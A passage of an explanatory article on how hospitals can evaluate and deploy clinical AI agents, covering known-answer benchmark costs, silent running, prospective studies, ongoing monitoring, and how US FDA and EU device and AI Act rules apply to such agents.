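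Known-answer tests are much cheaper and easier to repeat. Running Claude Opus 5 on CliniCARE-Bench cost an average of $2.05 per case, or about $1,500 for all 750 cases. GPT-5.6 Luna cost $0.21 per case, or about $160 in total. A program can compare the verdicts with the reference without a judge, and a hospital can rerun the test whenever the model changes.

Known-answer tests are a good first filter. A low score on fair questions is usually enough to reject an agent, because an agent that can't reliably find a patient's test results is unlikely to make good decisions based on them. A high score only means that more expensive tests are worthwhile. The argument in *PLOS Medicine* is much stronger for patient care than for reporting. Once defined, the number of patients who received a drug last year has one correct value, and if the method is sound, it doesn't matter much whether the agent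 took five queries or ten to find it.

### From test to practice

A hospital should start by testing an agent on its own questions. Chatrath, Zhu and Xue also advise organisations to test agents on their own workflows and find the work that an agent can do reliably. The paired test described earlier, which uses about 200 recent requests in both their original and a precise wording, would suit this. Before testing, the hospital should decide what score is good enough and which errors, perhaps including a wrong patient identity, would rule the agent out whatever its average score.

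The next step is silent running, in which the agent answers real requests as they arrive, but staff work as usual and nobody acts on its answers. This tests the agent on current data, including late results and new codes, without putting patients at risk. When the agent and the staff disagree, an expert who doesn't know which answer came from the agent should decide between them, because staff make mistakes too. As with the registry entries, it takes about 300 answers without a serious error to suggest that the serious error rate is below 1%.

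Silent running can't show how people will use the answers, so the third step is a prospective study that follows staff as they work with the agent. To evaluate its use in reporting, the hospital could randomly assign requests to analysts working alone or with the agent, then compare the reports' accuracy and the time they took. To evaluate its use in patient care, the hospital would need to compare patients whose clinicians use the agent with patients whose clinicians don't. Ahn recommends measuring missed findings, clinicians' workload and outcomes that matter to patients, as well as the correctness of the final output. An agent that saves ten minutes of analysis but requires fifteen minutes of checking would not be worth buying, even if every final answer were correct.

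A hospital has to keep monitoring the agent after it enters routine use. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* (2026) recommends recording near misses, failures to alert a person, outdated advice that the agent keeps repeating, and problems with handoffs between the agent and staff. The hospital should also rerun its questions with known answers whenever the developer changes the model or the hospital changes its database. It should keep some questions private and replace them from time to time, so that nobody tunes the agent to them.

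The nephrology paper argues that patient outcomes should be confirmatory evidence, and that an agent hasn't failed just because outcomes don't improve in the short term. This is sensible for kidney disease, where a decline can take years to measure. But someone could use the same argument to excuse an agent that never helps anyone. A hospital that relies on process measures should say in advance which outcome it expects to improve, and by when.

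Not every use needs all of these steps at full scale. A researcher who reads every query can begin using the agent after the local test, if the usual privacy and ethics rules allow access to the data. Routine reporting also needs silent running and regular audits. An agent that influences treatment needs every step, and if it can write orders, a person should approve each order until there is strong evidence that approval is unnecessary.

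### Where US and EU rules place these agents

In the US and the EU, the rules for medical devices depend mainly on what software is intended to do, not on whether it uses AI. US law excludes software for the administrative support of a health care facility, including business analytics and information about patient populations. An agent that only produces monthly counts would therefore normally fall outside the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) device rules.

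US law also excludes some software that supports clinical decisions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information such as records or guidelines, and must give its recommendations to health professionals. It must also let them review the basis of a recommendation for themselves, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. An agent that shows a doctor its sources and calculations may qualify. One that gives only a conclusion probably would not, and neither would one that advises patients directly.

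The EU draws a similar line between groups and individuals. Under official guidance on its Medical Device Regulation, software intended only to aggregate population data, or for epidemiological studies or registers, is not a medical device. Software that provides information for decisions about a patient's diagnosis or treatment generally is a medical device. It usually falls into class IIa or higher, which requires an assessment by an independent body. An AI system that needs this assessment also counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, which adds requirements for record-keeping, data quality and human oversight. The European Commission proposed changes to both laws in late 2025, so developers should check the current text and deadlines.

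The device rules will therefore often cover an agent that advises on a patient's treatment but not one used for research or reporting. A hospital that buys an agent for monthly reports and later lets doctors use it at the bedside could face new legal obligations even if the software hasn't changed.
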